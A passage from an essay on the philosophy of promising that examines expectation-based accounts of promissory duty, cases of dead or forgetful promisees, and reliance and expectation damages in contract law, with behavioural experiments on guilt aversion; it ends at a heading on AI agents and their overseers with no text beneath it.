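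So a small push can have a large effect. Suppose Ruth has a current-expectation duty, but she turns up late all week and Tom's confidence falls from 90% to 55%. Her duty then disappears, which gives him reason to lower his confidence another 25 points, to 30%. Conversely, if he starts at 55% and she leaves her car keys with him as a pledge, his confidence might rise to 65%. That would create the duty and justify confidence of 90%.

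Under F, Ruth can avoid being bound by lowering Tom's confidence only if she does it before or while she promises. For example, if a manager demands a promise that an employee would rather not make, the employee could make it so feebly that the manager doesn't believe it. She might then also fail to meet another of F's conditions, because she isn't trying to give assurance. A promisor who sincerely tries to convince people but fails because of her record does meet that condition, and F still doesn't bind her.

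### Where the belief could come from

Wallace and Kolodny think the missing assurance comes from the social practice of promising. In their hybrid theory, people have a moral duty to do their part in upholding the practice. Tom knows this, so he has reason to expect the lift, and F then gives Ruth a further duty to him. Beddor says in *Moorean Promises* that the practice-based duty in this theory doesn't depend on the promisee's expectations. So the Pal has this duty even if nobody believes him.

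He lacks the duty under F, which was supposed to explain why he owes the money to his lender in particular. Encarnacion objects that Wallace and Kolodny still need to explain how people can become bound to someone they have failed to convince. They could say that the practice itself requires promisors to treat the promisee as the person they owe, but then F seems to add little.

The practice view may have its own trouble explaining how promising began. As van Roojen points out, the first people who made promises had no existing practice to uphold, so they can't have had a duty to uphold it. They must have kept their promises because they mistakenly thought they were bound.

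In defence of Scanlon, van Roojen argues that people often form beliefs that depend on one another without reasoning badly. Before mobile phones were common, van Roojen was driving a rental truck to Nebraska while Jennifer followed in an old Renault, and they lost each other. Each concluded that it made sense to phone van Roojen's parents, whose house in Illinois they had left earlier that day. They called about five minutes apart. Calling made sense for each of them only because the other was likely to call, and the other was likely to call only because it made sense to.

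The economist Thomas Schelling found the same kind of reasoning when he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station. Its prominence gave each person a weak reason to expect the other there. That expectation gave each a reason to go there, which made the expectation stronger.

Ruth can give Tom a weak reason of this kind by deciding to drive him and telling him so. Since people are generally expected to be truthful, he has some grounds for believing her. F then gives her some reason to drive him, which gives Tom more grounds for believing her, and so on. They can both see where the reasoning leads, so they needn't go through it step by step.

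Van Roojen answers the worry that Tom's belief is wishful thinking by pointing out that it will be true if Tom adopts it, as long as Ruth means well and the other conditions hold. But disbelief can be self-fulfilling in much the same way. So the argument works only if the initial reason is good enough to push Tom towards belief, and the Pal's word gives a lender almost no reason at all. Van Roojen thinks F should also cover partial confidence, perhaps with a correspondingly weaker duty. In that case the Pal might be slightly bound if his promise made the lender a little more hopeful, but he would not be bound if it made no difference to the lender.

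Wallace and Kolodny's doubt about whether a sincere intention will persist still applies. Encarnacion answers it with a story about Phil, who tells Gustavo that he intends to go to the symphony. Phil knows that Gustavo will spend money because of this and that any passing whim could change his own mind, but he doesn't mention the whims, and he ends up staying at home to watch cartoons. Encarnacion thinks Phil has broken Principle D by failing to take due care. If Tom thinks Ruth takes D seriously, he can infer that her intention is reasonably firm, which is enough assurance for F to apply.

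This seems a good answer for Ruth. It doesn't help the Pal, whose record suggests that he doesn't take D seriously either.

Beddor notes that it sounds odd to say, "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will," and argues that the best explanation is that people should promise only what they know they will do. Listeners may assume that speakers are following this norm unless they have reason to think otherwise. Nobody can know something false, so if Ruth knows that she will drive Tom, she will. Tom can therefore expect the lift without first assuming that she has a moral duty to provide it. But the Pal's lender has plenty of reason to think that the Pal isn't following the norm. If the Pal's duty to repay depends on giving the lender reason to expect repayment, he again seems to have no such duty.

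Roth's solution gives the promisee a more active part. To accept Ruth's promise, Tom must intend that she drive him, much as he might intend to go shopping himself. Some philosophers think that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. People don't usually infer this belief from evidence, such as noticing that they are walking towards the supermarket. If Roth is right, Tom comes to believe that Ruth will drive him when he accepts her promise, and this triggers F.

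Wallace and Kolodny had considered whether a promisee might decide to believe. They replied that people can't form beliefs at will without evidence, and that Ruth wouldn't have *led* Tom to a belief he formed in this way. Roth says she does lead him to it, by inviting him to settle whether she will drive. He accepts voluntarily, and the belief comes with his acceptance.

Intending another person's act is harder than intending one's own, because the other person can refuse. Roth replies that people don't directly control their own future acts either, and that Tom can rely on Ruth's conscience much as he relies on his own later self. But nobody can reasonably intend what he is sure won't happen. Roth concludes that you can't genuinely accept the Pal's promise, and that the Pal isn't bound by it.

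To help the Pal become able to make binding promises again, Roth suggests that you and he could pretend to make and accept one, as adults do with children who are learning how promises work. The pretence could teach him to be reliable, because you would both have a real commitment to see it through. But seeing it through would mean giving you back a real $100. It is unclear what he is practising if he doesn't owe you that money, and if he does owe it, he is already bound in almost every way that matters.

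### Binding promisors whom nobody believes

Most of these replies explain how an ordinary promisor can get people to believe her. They don't explain why the Pal, whom nobody believes, has a duty to keep his promise, because they still make that duty depend on someone's belief.

On Friedrich and Southwood's view, a promisor invites trust and must not betray it. People can trust someone without being confident about what he will do. Parents might trust a teenager with the house for a weekend and still think there is a fair chance of a party. So the Pal could be bound to a lender who has some faith in him but expects to lose the money. If she has no faith in him at all, he has no trust to betray. The view could still count him as bound as long as she doesn't turn down his invitation, but then his duty wouldn't depend on whether she actually trusts him. If Daisy's father is bound only while she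 trusts him, he can free himself by letting her down until she no longer does.

Encarnacion's solution is to require only that the promisor try to assure the promisee. Under the revised principle, F\*, a promisor is bound if he acts with the aim of assuring the promisee, has good reason to believe that she knows this, intends her to know it, and knows that she knows it. He must then perform unless she consents otherwise or he has a special justification. F\* binds the Pal, the plumber and the plumber's son. Encarnacion still regards assurance as the main value of promising, just as cutting is the main value of knives even though some knives are blunt.

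F\* doesn't require the promisee to want assurance, so a boring guest could bind himself to attend a party where the host would rather not see him. Encarnacion accepts this because the host can release the guest, and because people sometimes have their own reasons for wanting to be bound.

A more serious difficulty is that people can't normally aim at something they believe to be impossible. Suppose the Pal knows that nothing he says will convince anyone. When he promises to repay the loan, he may only be saying what is expected of him, not trying to give assurance. Knowing that his reputation is this bad could then release him from F\* too. Encarnacion could say that the Pal is at least trying to give the lender a reason to believe him, even if he expects the lender not to be convinced. But a promisor who expects that might not even try to give a reason.

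One can avoid the difficulty by treating a promise as a way of making oneself accountable to someone for a future act. The Pal can do this whatever anyone believes, because his promise to repay gives the lender the standing to demand the money and to resent him for not paying. This also explains why the plumber's customer asked him for a promise when she knew he was always late. She couldn't count on him to come at noon, so she wanted to be able to hold him to it.

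On the accountability view, a promisor gains nothing from being disbelieved, but the view gives up the expectation theorist's explanation of how promises bind. It needs another explanation of how a person can become accountable just by saying so, which is close to what Hume found mysterious. Normative power theorists such as Shiffrin accept that people have this power and don't find it very mysterious.

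Scanlon might avoid going that far by applying his contractualist test to F\*. A rule that exempted promisors with bad reputations would leave their promisees unable to hold them to their promises, and would give other promisors less reason to protect their good reputations. Binding promisors with bad reputations would be only a small burden on them, because they can still decline to promise.

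## Promisees who die, forget or never find out

The Pal had to break several promises before his friends stopped expecting anything from him, but other promisors only have to wait. Some promisees die or forget before performance is due, so they have no expectation left to disappoint. Others keep expecting performance and never learn that it didn't happen.

### The desert island and the deathbed

Philosophers first used dead promisees as an objection to act utilitarianism, the theory that people should always do whatever has the best consequences. Act utilitarians usually explain the duty to keep a promise partly by the promisee's expectations. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, W. D. Ross (1939) discusses an example from one of them, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, in which keeping a promise would give the promisee 1,000 units of benefit and breaking it would give someone else 1,002. Pickard-Cambridge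 thought the promisor should still keep the promise if keeping it would give the promisee more than one extra unit of pleasure and breaking it would cause the promisee more than one unit of disappointment. If each is 1.5 units, keeping the promise produces a total of 1,001.5 units and breaking it produces 1,000.5.

If the promisee dies, there is no pleasure or disappointment to count, so breaking the promise comes out ahead by 1,002 to 1,000. Ross used a case to show how odd this is. A dying man leaves property with a friend, who promises to pass it on to a third person. Nobody but the two of them knows about the promise, and the friend believes that the dead are unaware of what happens to the living. On Pickard-Cambridge's theory, the friend should give the property to whoever could use it best, even if that is himself. Ross calls this "an outrageous breach of trust". A utilitarian might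 reply that breaking the promise would damage the friend's character, but Ross thinks we fear this only because we already find the act detestable.

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, accepted the conclusion that Ross found outrageous. He imagines promising a friend who is dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital could do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thinks he ought to give it to the hospital. He admits that he would then have to lie about his friend's wishes, and that in practice he would probably keep the promise out of habit. He adds that other people would be rational to condemn him if they found out, perhaps from a note in a bottle, because condemning promise-breakers is useful even when a particular breach was right.

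Smart's opponents included rule utilitarians, who judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences. They can tell the survivor to pay the jockey club, since a rule of keeping promises does good overall. Smart counted the philosopher Nowell-Smith among them, though he suspected that Nowell-Smith had qualms. Nowell-Smith had written that ordinary people don't think the obligation to obey a rule depends on whether obeying it is beneficial in a particular case. Smart replied that ordinary people are probably confused, and that it is superstitious to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good.

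Roderick Firth suggested a case without a hospital, which Jan Narveson adapted in 1963. James Cargile's paper on the problem followed a year later. In Edward's retelling, in *Little-known objections to utilitarianism*, you and Jones are alone on a desert island. Jones grows flowers, and before he dies you promise to look after them. You have no interest in flowers, and tending them will make nobody happy. The question is whether the promise gives you any reason at all to tend them, not whether a greater good can outweigh it, as in Smart's case. An act utilitarian apparently has to say that the promise gives you no reason.

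In *Promising, Expecting, and Utility*, Narveson (1971) still defended the utilitarian account, arguing that several well-known objections to it fail and putting the main emphasis on the reasonable expectations that promises raise. On this view, there seems to be little reason to water the flowers, because Jones no longer expects anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from D. H. Hodgson that challenges Smart's position. If everyone knows that a promisor will do whatever is best when the time comes, his promise gives them little reason to expect the promised act. Smart's survivor could reassure his dying friend only because the friend didn't know that he would decide this way.

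Scanlon can argue that dying people have unusually strong reasons to want assurance, because they won't be able to check what happens or do anything about it. They can have it only if promises still bind after they die. Under Principle F, the survivor is bound because he gave his friend assurance while the friend was alive, and the friend can no longer consent to release him. Death therefore makes the duty harder to escape, whereas a duty that depended on the friend's current expectations would end as soon as he died.

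### Promisees who can't form expectations

F still requires the promisee to have expected something at the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Leonard objects that small children and people with severe cognitive limitations may be unable to form the expectations these theories require, yet promisors seem obliged to keep promises to them too.

Suppose a woman promises her newborn nephew that she will save for his education. She hasn't led him to expect anything, so F doesn't bind her. Encarnacion's revised principle, which requires only that the promisor try to give assurance, doesn't bind her either, since nobody can seriously try to assure a newborn. On these theories, the aunt has no need to lower her nephew's expectations, because she was never bound.

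An expectation theorist could say that the aunt made the promise to her nephew's parents. This is often true, but she might have made it while she was alone with him. Ingrid Albrecht suggests that a promisor can accept on the child's behalf if she is already responsible for him, as a parent is, but this may not cover an aunt. Hallie Liberto argues more generally that a promisee's acceptance can come after the obligation has begun, which would let the nephew accept years later, but then the obligation begins before he expects anything.

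### Waiting for someone to forget

Suppose Ruth promises in January to lend Tom her cottage for a week in August. By July she would rather rent it out, and Tom has forgotten the promise. If her duty depends on what Tom currently expects, she is free to rent it out, whether he forgot naturally or because she gave him a drug that erased the memory. She also has a reason not to mention August, since reminding him might bring the duty back.

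Under a fixed duty, she still owes him the week, because forgetting her promise doesn't release her from it.

Ross thinks that a recent promise binds more strongly than an old one, partly because the promisee's expectation is more intense. He suggests thinking of the duty to provide a promised benefit as *n* times as strong as the duty to provide the same benefit without a promise. If *n* were 5 in January, it might be 3 by August, but Ross holds that it is always greater than 1. Ruth could therefore weaken her duty by waiting, but never reduce it to what she would owe Tom if she had promised him nothing.

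Tom's forgetting may also be a sign that he no longer wants the cottage, in which case it is his loss of interest that matters. Riedener and Schwind's violinist became less bound by her promise not to play on Sundays as her neighbour went deaf. If he had only forgotten the promise, her playing would annoy him just as much.

Some people ask for promises because they expect to forget. A woman with early dementia might ask her husband to promise to visit every Sunday once she moves into a care home. She knows she may eventually remember neither the promise nor the previous visit. Like the dying friend, she wanted assurance about a time when she would no longer have it, so it would be absurd for her husband to say that her forgetting frees him.

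### Breaches that nobody discovers

A secret breach leaves the promisee's expectation in place. Suppose the visitor who promised to keep Harold's secret tells it to strangers in another country, and Harold never finds out. Harold stays as calm as he would have been if the visitor had kept quiet.

The visitor hasn't made Harold feel let down, but he has disappointed Harold's expectation in the sense of making it false. The guilt formula in the trust game uses this sense of disappointment, so B feels guilty even if A can't tell why she got nothing. A secret breach can therefore be wrong under a theory based on expectations, if what counts in that theory is whether expectations come true.

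A theory based only on the promisee's peace of mind has much more trouble here. Suppose, in Pickard-Cambridge's example, that the promisor breaks the promise but the promisee happily believes she kept it. Breaking it now scores 1,002 plus 1.5 for his pleasure, or 1,003.5, while keeping it still scores 1,001.5. On this theory, the promisor does best by breaking the promise and hiding it well. If she later feels guilty, concern for his peace of mind also gives her a reason not to confess.

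This seems to misidentify Harold's complaint. If he learned the truth ten years later, he would be upset because the visitor had told the story. His distress might make things worse, but it can't be the whole wrong, or the person who broke the news to him would share the blame.

On a view like Shiffrin's, which ties promises to relationships, Harold can complain that the visitor let him carry on a friendship on false terms. Owens could say that the visitor made a decision that was Harold's to make. Neither complaint requires Harold to find out.

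Some theorists would deny that Harold still has a complaint based on the promise. Hurd (2017), in *Promises Schmomises*, bases the promisor's duties on injuries caused by reliance and gives no weight to the mere fact of a promise. The promise did not lead Harold to change any of his plans, so on this account it seems to give him no complaint.

### A separate duty not to deceive

The main general reply to these cases is that expectation theorists don't need the promise to explain why Ruth may not drug Tom. Everyone has a separate duty not to deceive or harm others, which forbids tampering with a promisee's mind. It also forbids telling Harold that his secret is safe when it isn't, deleting the cottage from Tom's calendar so that he forgets, and hastening a promisee's death.

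But breaking this duty doesn't lead to the same remedy as breaking a promise. In one of Riedener and Schwind's examples, Alice promises to meet Brandon at a pub at eight, supposedly for drinks, though she knows a curfew begins at 8.01. They think she wrongs him by misleading him and may have to make amends, but needn't turn up just to go home again. Deceiving someone and failing to do what you promised are separate wrongs. Likewise, if Ruth drugs Tom in July, her duty not to harm him explains what she did wrong in July but doesn't by itself entitle him to the cottage in August.

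A defender could say that Ruth has to undo the damage by telling Tom what he has forgotten. If he then expected the cottage again, her duty would return. But Tom would have just learned that Ruth drugged him, so he might not expect her to keep her promise.

The reply doesn't cover natural forgetting. If Tom forgets on his own, Ruth can stay silent without deceiving him. He isn't relying on the cottage, so she has no reliance loss to prevent under Principle L. If they never fixed a date, she could also put him off with truthful excuses until he stopped thinking about it.

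Extending the separate duty to require promisors to remind promisees assumes that a promise survives being forgotten, which a current-expectation theorist denies. Ruth has to remind Tom about the cottage because she still owes him a week there, and she has no duty to remind him of everything else he would be glad to remember.

Even where the separate duty applies, it usually outweighs the incentive without removing it. Suppose B in the trust game has a guilt weight of 1. He gets 10 by rolling. If he could pay *k* to make A forget his promise and expect nothing, he could keep the money and get 14 − *k*. If *d* is the dollar value he puts on not tampering with her mind, he will tamper when *k* + *d* is less than 4, so a *d* of 5 is enough to stop him. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, he would tamper when *k* + *d* was less than 40, and the same *d* might no longer be enough.

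If he instead treated tampering as absolutely forbidden, he would never drug A, but he would still be better off if she forgot. If she forgot naturally, *k* and *d* would both be zero, and he would keep the $14 without guilt. Tying his guilt to what she expected just after he promised would remove his reason to want her to forget.

### Interests that outlast awareness

Another reply is that promises protect interests people can have without being aware of them. Harold has an interest in his story staying untold, and the visitor can damage that interest without his knowledge. Tom would still benefit from a week at the cottage after forgetting that Ruth had promised it.

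It is more controversial to say that a broken promise can wrong the dead. Suppose you uproot Jones's flowers while he is asleep, an hour before he dies. He never notices, but if Harold can have a complaint about a secret breach, so can Jones. It would be strange if you could avoid the complaint by waiting two hours, until Jones was dead. One objection is that a dead person can't be worse off because he no longer exists. A defender can answer that you wrong the living Jones, who trusted you to do something after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to David Boonin's 2019 book *Dead Wrong* for a survey of this dispute.

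Riedener and Schwind need an answer to it, because they hold that a promise strengthens a reason the promisor already had to do something for the promisee's sake. They think that promising to count the blades of grass in a garden for no reason creates no duty. If nothing can be done for Jones's sake once he is dead, your promise to water his flowers would create no duty either. Their view also replaces the incentive with another instead of removing it. The violinist gains nothing if her neighbour forgets her promise, but she does gain if he loses his hearing, so there must again be a separate duty not to deafen him.

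Liberman's theory in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* doesn't require the dead to have interests. She also thinks dead promisees are a problem for Owens, because the authority he says a promise transfers needs a living person to hold it. On her theory, a promisor expresses a resolution to act if the promisee accepts. Publicly expressing a resolution commits the speaker to it, even if she is insincere. Neither the promisee's later death nor his forgetting changes what she expressed. Her theory therefore gives you a clear reason to water the flowers, though it is less clear why you would owe this to Jones.

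### What the promisee would have agreed to

Some promises do lapse when the promisee dies. In an example Ross takes from Pickard-Cambridge, one sick musician promises another that he will put a new string on the other man's violin by five o'clock. At a quarter to five the owner is clearly dying. Ross agrees that the promise no longer binds, because both men assumed that the owner would be well enough to play. If the promisor had stated this condition at the start, the owner would have accepted it. But if the promisor had broken the old string himself and promised the new one to make up for it, he would still owe the repair to the owner's heirs.

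This suggests that a promise binds unless the promisee would have accepted an exception for the situation that arose. Jones would not have accepted an exception for his own death, and the woman with dementia would not have accepted one for forgetting. The man on the island might have agreed to let the money go elsewhere if the jockey club closed down, but presumably not just because a hospital could do more good with it.

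If the test is what the promisee would have accepted when the promise was made, knowing the relevant facts, Ruth can't pass it by drugging Tom in July. But promisors may be tempted to guess in their own favour. Ross warns against conditions that a promisor adds secretly or invents afterwards to suit himself. Ruth can avoid guessing by reminding Tom about the cottage and asking whether he still wants it, but a survivor can't ask his dead friend. He has a better case for paying the hospital if the friend often gave money to hospitals, and a much worse case for keeping the money on the grounds that the friend would have wanted him to.

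## Duties that follow reliance: contract law and strategic promisees

Forgetting a promise doesn't undo what the promisee has already done because of it. If Tom has made no other plans, he still needs a ride to the airport even if Ruth convinces him on Friday night that she won't come. A theory that ties the duty to reliance therefore makes it harder for Ruth to escape her duty late in the week, but earlier she may be able to stop him from relying on her at all.

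### An invitation to rely

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson treats promising as one way of giving one's word. If Ruth asserts to Tom that something is true, thereby invites him to rely on its truth, and he accepts the invitation, then she has given him her word. He then has a claim against her to its being true. What she asserts can concern the future, like a lift on Saturday, or the past, as when a seller gives a buyer her word that the roof has never leaked.

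The invitation matters because reliance alone doesn't create a duty of this kind. Craswell (1989), in *Contract Law, Default Rules, and the Philosophy of Promising*, imagines a stranger who tells you he has run up debts because he believed you were about to give him $50,000. You might have a slight reason to help him, but nothing like the duty you would have if you had promised him the money.

On Thomson's account, Tom has his claim as soon as he accepts, before he has made any plans, so Ruth can't cancel it by ringing him that evening. But Thomson also thinks a claim is more stringent the worse off its holder would be if the other person failed to respect it. Ruth can therefore keep Tom's claim weak by discouraging him from relying on her, and he can strengthen it by making himself more dependent on her.

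### When relying makes a promise binding

American courts traditionally enforced a promise only if the promisor had bargained for something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. This rule could hurt people who relied on the promise of a gift. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, in which an Alabama man wrote to his brother's widow in 1840, offering her a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved about sixty miles with her children. Two years later he put her in an uncomfortable house in the woods, then made her leave. A jury awarded her $200, but the state's highest court reversed the judgment because most of the judges considered the promise "a mere gratuity".

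Section 90 of the *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law first published in 1932, makes some of these promises enforceable. Under this rule, called *promissory estoppel*, a promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably expect it to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, it does so, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The 1981 version adds that courts may limit the remedy "as justice requires". It also makes promises to charities binding without proof that the charity relied on them.

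*The Role of Reliance in Contract Damages* (Slawson, 1990) discusses the best-known case, *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965). A company assured a man that he would get a franchised store if he learned the business and invested $18,000. Over several years, at the company's insistence, he gave up his own businesses and moved his family around Wisconsin, while the company raised the price to $34,000. He couldn't find the money and sued. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that the parties had never agreed on enough details to form a contract, but that the company's promises were binding under section 90. It awarded him what he had lost by relying on them.

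An ordinary bargain binds both sides as soon as they make it, but under section 90, a promisor who phones to back out before the promisee has done anything usually owes nothing.

### What backing out costs

Courts have two main ways to calculate what a promise-breaker should pay. *Reliance damages* put the promisee in the position he would have been in without the promise, usually by repaying what he spent. *Expectation damages* put him in the position he would have been in if the promisor had performed. As Slawson explains, expectation damages are the normal remedy for breach of contract.

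Suppose Ruth agrees to rent Tom a food van for a festival on Saturday for $300, payable on the day. He plans to spend $900 on ingredients and staff during the week and to sell $2,000 worth of food, which would leave him an $800 profit. If he can't find another van and everything he has spent is wasted, Ruth owes him the following:

| When Ruth backs out | What Tom has spent | Reliance damages | Expectation damages |
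|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $0 | $0 | $800 |
| Wednesday | $300 | $300 | $1,100 |
| Friday | $900 | $900 | $1,700 |

Suppose a film crew offers Ruth $700 for the van, which is $400 more than Tom is paying. Under reliance damages, she gains $400 by backing out on Monday and $100 on Wednesday, but loses $500 on Friday. Under expectation damages, she loses at least $400 whichever day she backs out.

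Reliance damages therefore reward Ruth for discouraging Tom from spending money. If she thinks a better offer might arrive on Friday, she could tell him on Wednesday that the van has been having problems and he should wait before buying anything else. She could then take the film crew's offer and still come out $100 ahead. Under expectation damages, the same trick would cut the damages she owes from $1,700 to $1,100, but she would still lose money by backing out.

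As Stone and Stremitzer report in *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In* (2020), scholars seem to agree that judges usually award expectation damages in promissory estoppel cases too. The promisor therefore gains much less by limiting the promisee's spending. The promisor can still gain by backing out before the promisee relies at all, because the promise isn't yet binding.

The two measures differ less if Tom turned down a similar van to take Ruth's. He then gave up an $800 profit because of her promise, and a court that counted this loss would award him $800 even on Monday. Goetz and Scott (1980), in *Enforcing Promises*, argue that this is typical of competitive markets, where accepting one offer means passing up another that is nearly as good. Courts often miss such losses because they look only at what the promisee spent.

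The amount a promisee spends in reliance on a promise can also exceed his loss when it is broken. In Goetz and Scott's example, a man has $100, which he would normally divide equally between the present and the future. Someone promises to give him another $50 later, so he spends $75 now. If the gift never arrives, he has only $25 left for later. He is worse off, but by less than the extra $25 he spent, because he got some enjoyment from spending it.

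### Announcing a breach in advance

The English case *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853) decided what happens when a promisor announces that he won't perform. De la Tour had hired Hochster as a courier for a three-month tour of Europe starting on 1 June 1852. On 11 May he wrote that he had changed his mind. Hochster sued later that month, and De la Tour objected that he couldn't have broken the contract before the tour was due to start.

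The court sided with Hochster. Lord Campbell reasoned that if Hochster had to wait until June to sue, he would have to keep himself free for a job he knew he wouldn't get. It was better to let him treat the contract as broken at once and look for other work.

Lawyers call an announcement like De la Tour's a *repudiation*. It was honest, came in advance, and left Hochster with no reason to expect the job. It would have ended a current-expectation duty, but the court treated it as a breach and let Hochster sue before the job was due to start.

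After a repudiation, the promisee can't recover losses that he could reasonably have avoided. Hochster had found similar work starting in July, so his pay from it would count against his damages. In *Rockingham County v. Luten Bridge Co.* (1929), a US appeals court applied the same rule to a company that went on building a bridge in North Carolina after the county had cancelled it. The company could claim for the work it had done before the cancellation and for its lost profit, but not for the cost of the work it did afterwards.

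This rule gives Ruth a good reason to tell Tom early. Suppose he could rent another van for $450 on Monday, but none will be left by Friday. If she backs out on Monday, she owes him only the extra $150. She comes out $250 ahead by taking the film crew's offer, and Tom still makes his $800. If there had been no other van on Monday, the warning would have lowered his expectations just as much, but she would still have owed him $800.

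### How liability changes what people promise

Goetz and Scott point out that the rules on damages also affect which promises people make. Promisors know that events may make them regret a promise. If they would have to pay for breaking it, they can protect themselves by adding conditions ("quality precautions") or by making fewer promises ("quantity precautions"). Ruth might say that Tom can have the van unless a film crew wants it, or she might not offer it at all.

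Both precautions lower Tom's expectations before he relies on Ruth. A condition can even help him by revealing a risk he would otherwise have missed. If Ruth loses little by breaking promises, she has little reason to mention such risks, and Tom may rely on her too much. He may also do so if he knows she will repay every dollar he loses. Goetz and Scott would therefore deny him damages for losses he could have avoided with little effort or expense.

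For promises made without a bargain, such as gifts, they derive an ideal level of damages:

D = R − [p / (1 − p)] × B

Here *p* is the promisor's reasonable estimate, when she promises, of the chance that she will perform. *R* is what the promisee loses by relying on the promise if she breaks it, and *B* is what he gains from knowing about the gift in advance if she keeps it. Suppose *R* is $400 and *B* is $100. A promisor who thought she was 50% likely to perform should pay $300 if she doesn't. At 75% she should pay $100, and at 80% she should pay nothing.

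The formula gives promisors credit for the good their promises were likely to do. If a promise is 80% likely to be kept, the promisee's expected gain of $80 equals his expected loss, and above 80% he expects to gain overall. Making promisors pay the promisee's full loss would discourage some of these promises. But Goetz and Scott accept that courts could hardly measure all this, and a promisor would have a motive to exaggerate how sure she had been.

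For bargains, they think expectation damages are a good approximation, partly because the promisee has often given up a similar offer. He can also pay more for a promise with fewer conditions.

Craswell doubts that theories of promising based on fidelity or individual freedom can settle the rules on remedies and excuses. Fidelity requires Ruth to do what she committed herself to, but those rules help define what that was. She could be equally faithful to a promise of "the van or your lost profit" and a promise of "the van or whatever you have spent". Respect for freedom suggests letting Ruth and Tom choose between these, but a court can't use it to decide which to assume if they never discussed it. Craswell allows that theories based on economic efficiency or the value of certain relationships may be able to settle this.

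A reliance theory seems to give a better account of damages, because it identifies a loss that the promisor is responsible for. But the amount Tom sensibly spends depends partly on what he would get back if Ruth let him down, so a court can't use his spending alone to decide how much he should get back. Thomson's theory may even favour expectation damages, since it gives Tom a claim to have the van.

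### Promisees who rely on purpose

If a promisor feels more bound when a promisee has more to lose, the promisee has an incentive to rely too much. Stone and Stremitzer tested this with 210 students at two University of California campuses. In the main version, two players could promise to share money with each other before they knew which of them would control it. The computer then made one of them the dictator, who could keep $15 or share and be left with $12. The recipient first chose how much to invest, from 0 to 6, which affected only the recipient's own payoff:

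| Recipient's investment | If the dictator shares | If the dictator doesn't | Loss if the dictator doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 1 | $12.25 | $5.00 | $7.25 |
| 3 | $11.75 | $3.00 | $8.75 |
| 6 | $11.00 | $0.00 | $11.00 |

Investing more than 1 lowers the recipient's payoff whatever the dictator does. Its only use is to make the dictator feel worse about not sharing, which Stone and Stremitzer call *psychological lock-in*.

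Suppose a dictator who has promised to share feels 35 cents of guilt for each dollar the recipient loses if he doesn't. Sharing costs him $3. If the recipient invests 1, his guilt for not sharing is about $2.54, so he keeps the money. If she invests 3, his guilt is about $3.06, so he shares. Investing 3 wastes 50 cents, but she ends up with $11.75 instead of $5. This strategy works only on dictators with a moderate guilt weight, the same people who had most to gain from lowering a promisee's expectations.

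Stone and Stremitzer analysed the choices of the 165 participants who said they fully understood the game. When nothing enforced the promises, 23% of recipients invested more than 1, compared with 14% in a version without messages. Dictators stated what they would do at every level of investment. They chose to share 41% of the time at an investment of 0, 39% at 1 and 49% at 6.

This suggests that some promisees try to lock promisors in and sometimes succeed, but the evidence is fairly weak. Both the difference in over-investment and the rise in sharing from 39% to 49% are statistically significant at the 5% level in some tests but not in others. At those rates, a recipient who took the tactic to its limit by investing 6 would also have earned less on average, about $5.40 compared with nearly $8.50 for one who invested nothing. Stone and Stremitzer speculate that some dictators disliked the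 manipulation and punished it.

In another version, dictators who broke a promise had to pay expectation damages, but only if the recipient had invested at least 1. Over-investment fell to 8%. Among dictators who had promised, the share who kept their word rose from 48% to 93%. But the share of participants who made promises fell from 82% to 64%, significant only at the 10% level. This gives some support to Goetz and Scott's prediction that liability leads people to promise less. Participants had to choose from fixed messages, so they couldn't add conditions of their own.

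When a recipient invested nothing, the dictator owed no damages in either version. Yet dictators who had made a promise shared only 25% of the time in the version with damages and 47% in the version without. Stone and Stremitzer suggest that dictators may have treated the recipient's failure to secure legal protection as a release from the promise. Failing to rely on a promise doesn't release the promisor, but if promisors act as though it does, promisees have another reason to rely.

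In *Maryland National Bank v. United Jewish Appeal Federation* (1979), a charity lost its claim to a gift that a donor had promised but died before paying. The charity had budgeted prudently and hadn't committed the unpaid money to any project, so the court found that it hadn't relied on the promise to its detriment. Stone and Stremitzer observe that the charity might well have won if it had pledged the money, even imprudently.

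A rule that requires reliance can therefore start a race, because the promisor gains by backing out before the promisee relies on the promise, and the promisee gains by relying first. Stone and Stremitzer recommend requiring less proof of reliance, or none, which would end the race. Courts could limit damages to reasonable reliance to discourage promisees from overspending.

### Telling the promisor what you stand to lose

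A promisee might put similar pressure on a promisor without spending anything, by telling her how much he would lose if she let him down. Cardella (2015), in *Exploiting the guilt aversion of others*, tested this tactic with 444 students at the University of Arizona, though none of them made promises. In the main game, A could end the game immediately, with $6 for A and $2 for B, or let B decide. B could then take $4 and give A $10, or take $6 and leave A with either $0 or $6, which were equally likely. A usually learned this amount before B decided and could reveal or withhold it, but couldn't lie about it. To make B feel as guilty as possible, A should have revealed the amount when it was $0 and withheld it when it was $6.

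Cardella combined the results with those of a version in which B always got to decide. B's chose the generous option 40% of the time when A revealed a zero, 11% when A revealed nothing and 6% when A revealed a six. But A's made little use of this, revealing 70% of the zeros and 60% of the sixes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

At those rates, revealing a zero was worth almost $3 to A on average, whereas hiding a six was worth only about 20 cents, so A's who revealed a six gave up very little. The 30% of A's who kept quiet about a zero are harder to explain. Cardella suggests that some didn't expect B to feel much guilt, while others may have felt guilty about making B feel guilty.

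The B's who responded to a zero may have disliked leaving someone with nothing, whatever that person expected. Cardella acknowledges that the experiment can't rule this out. *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* suggests otherwise, since its participants responded mainly to others' expectations, even when those others had nothing at stake. If promisors are similar, heavy reliance may affect them mostly because it shows how confident the promisee is.

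Tom does nothing wrong by truthfully telling Ruth that he will miss a $400 flight if she doesn't come, even if he hopes this will make her feel more bound. But if he had already booked a taxi as a backup and didn't mention it, he would be misleading her about what depends on her promise.

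## AI agents: their promises and their overseers' beliefs

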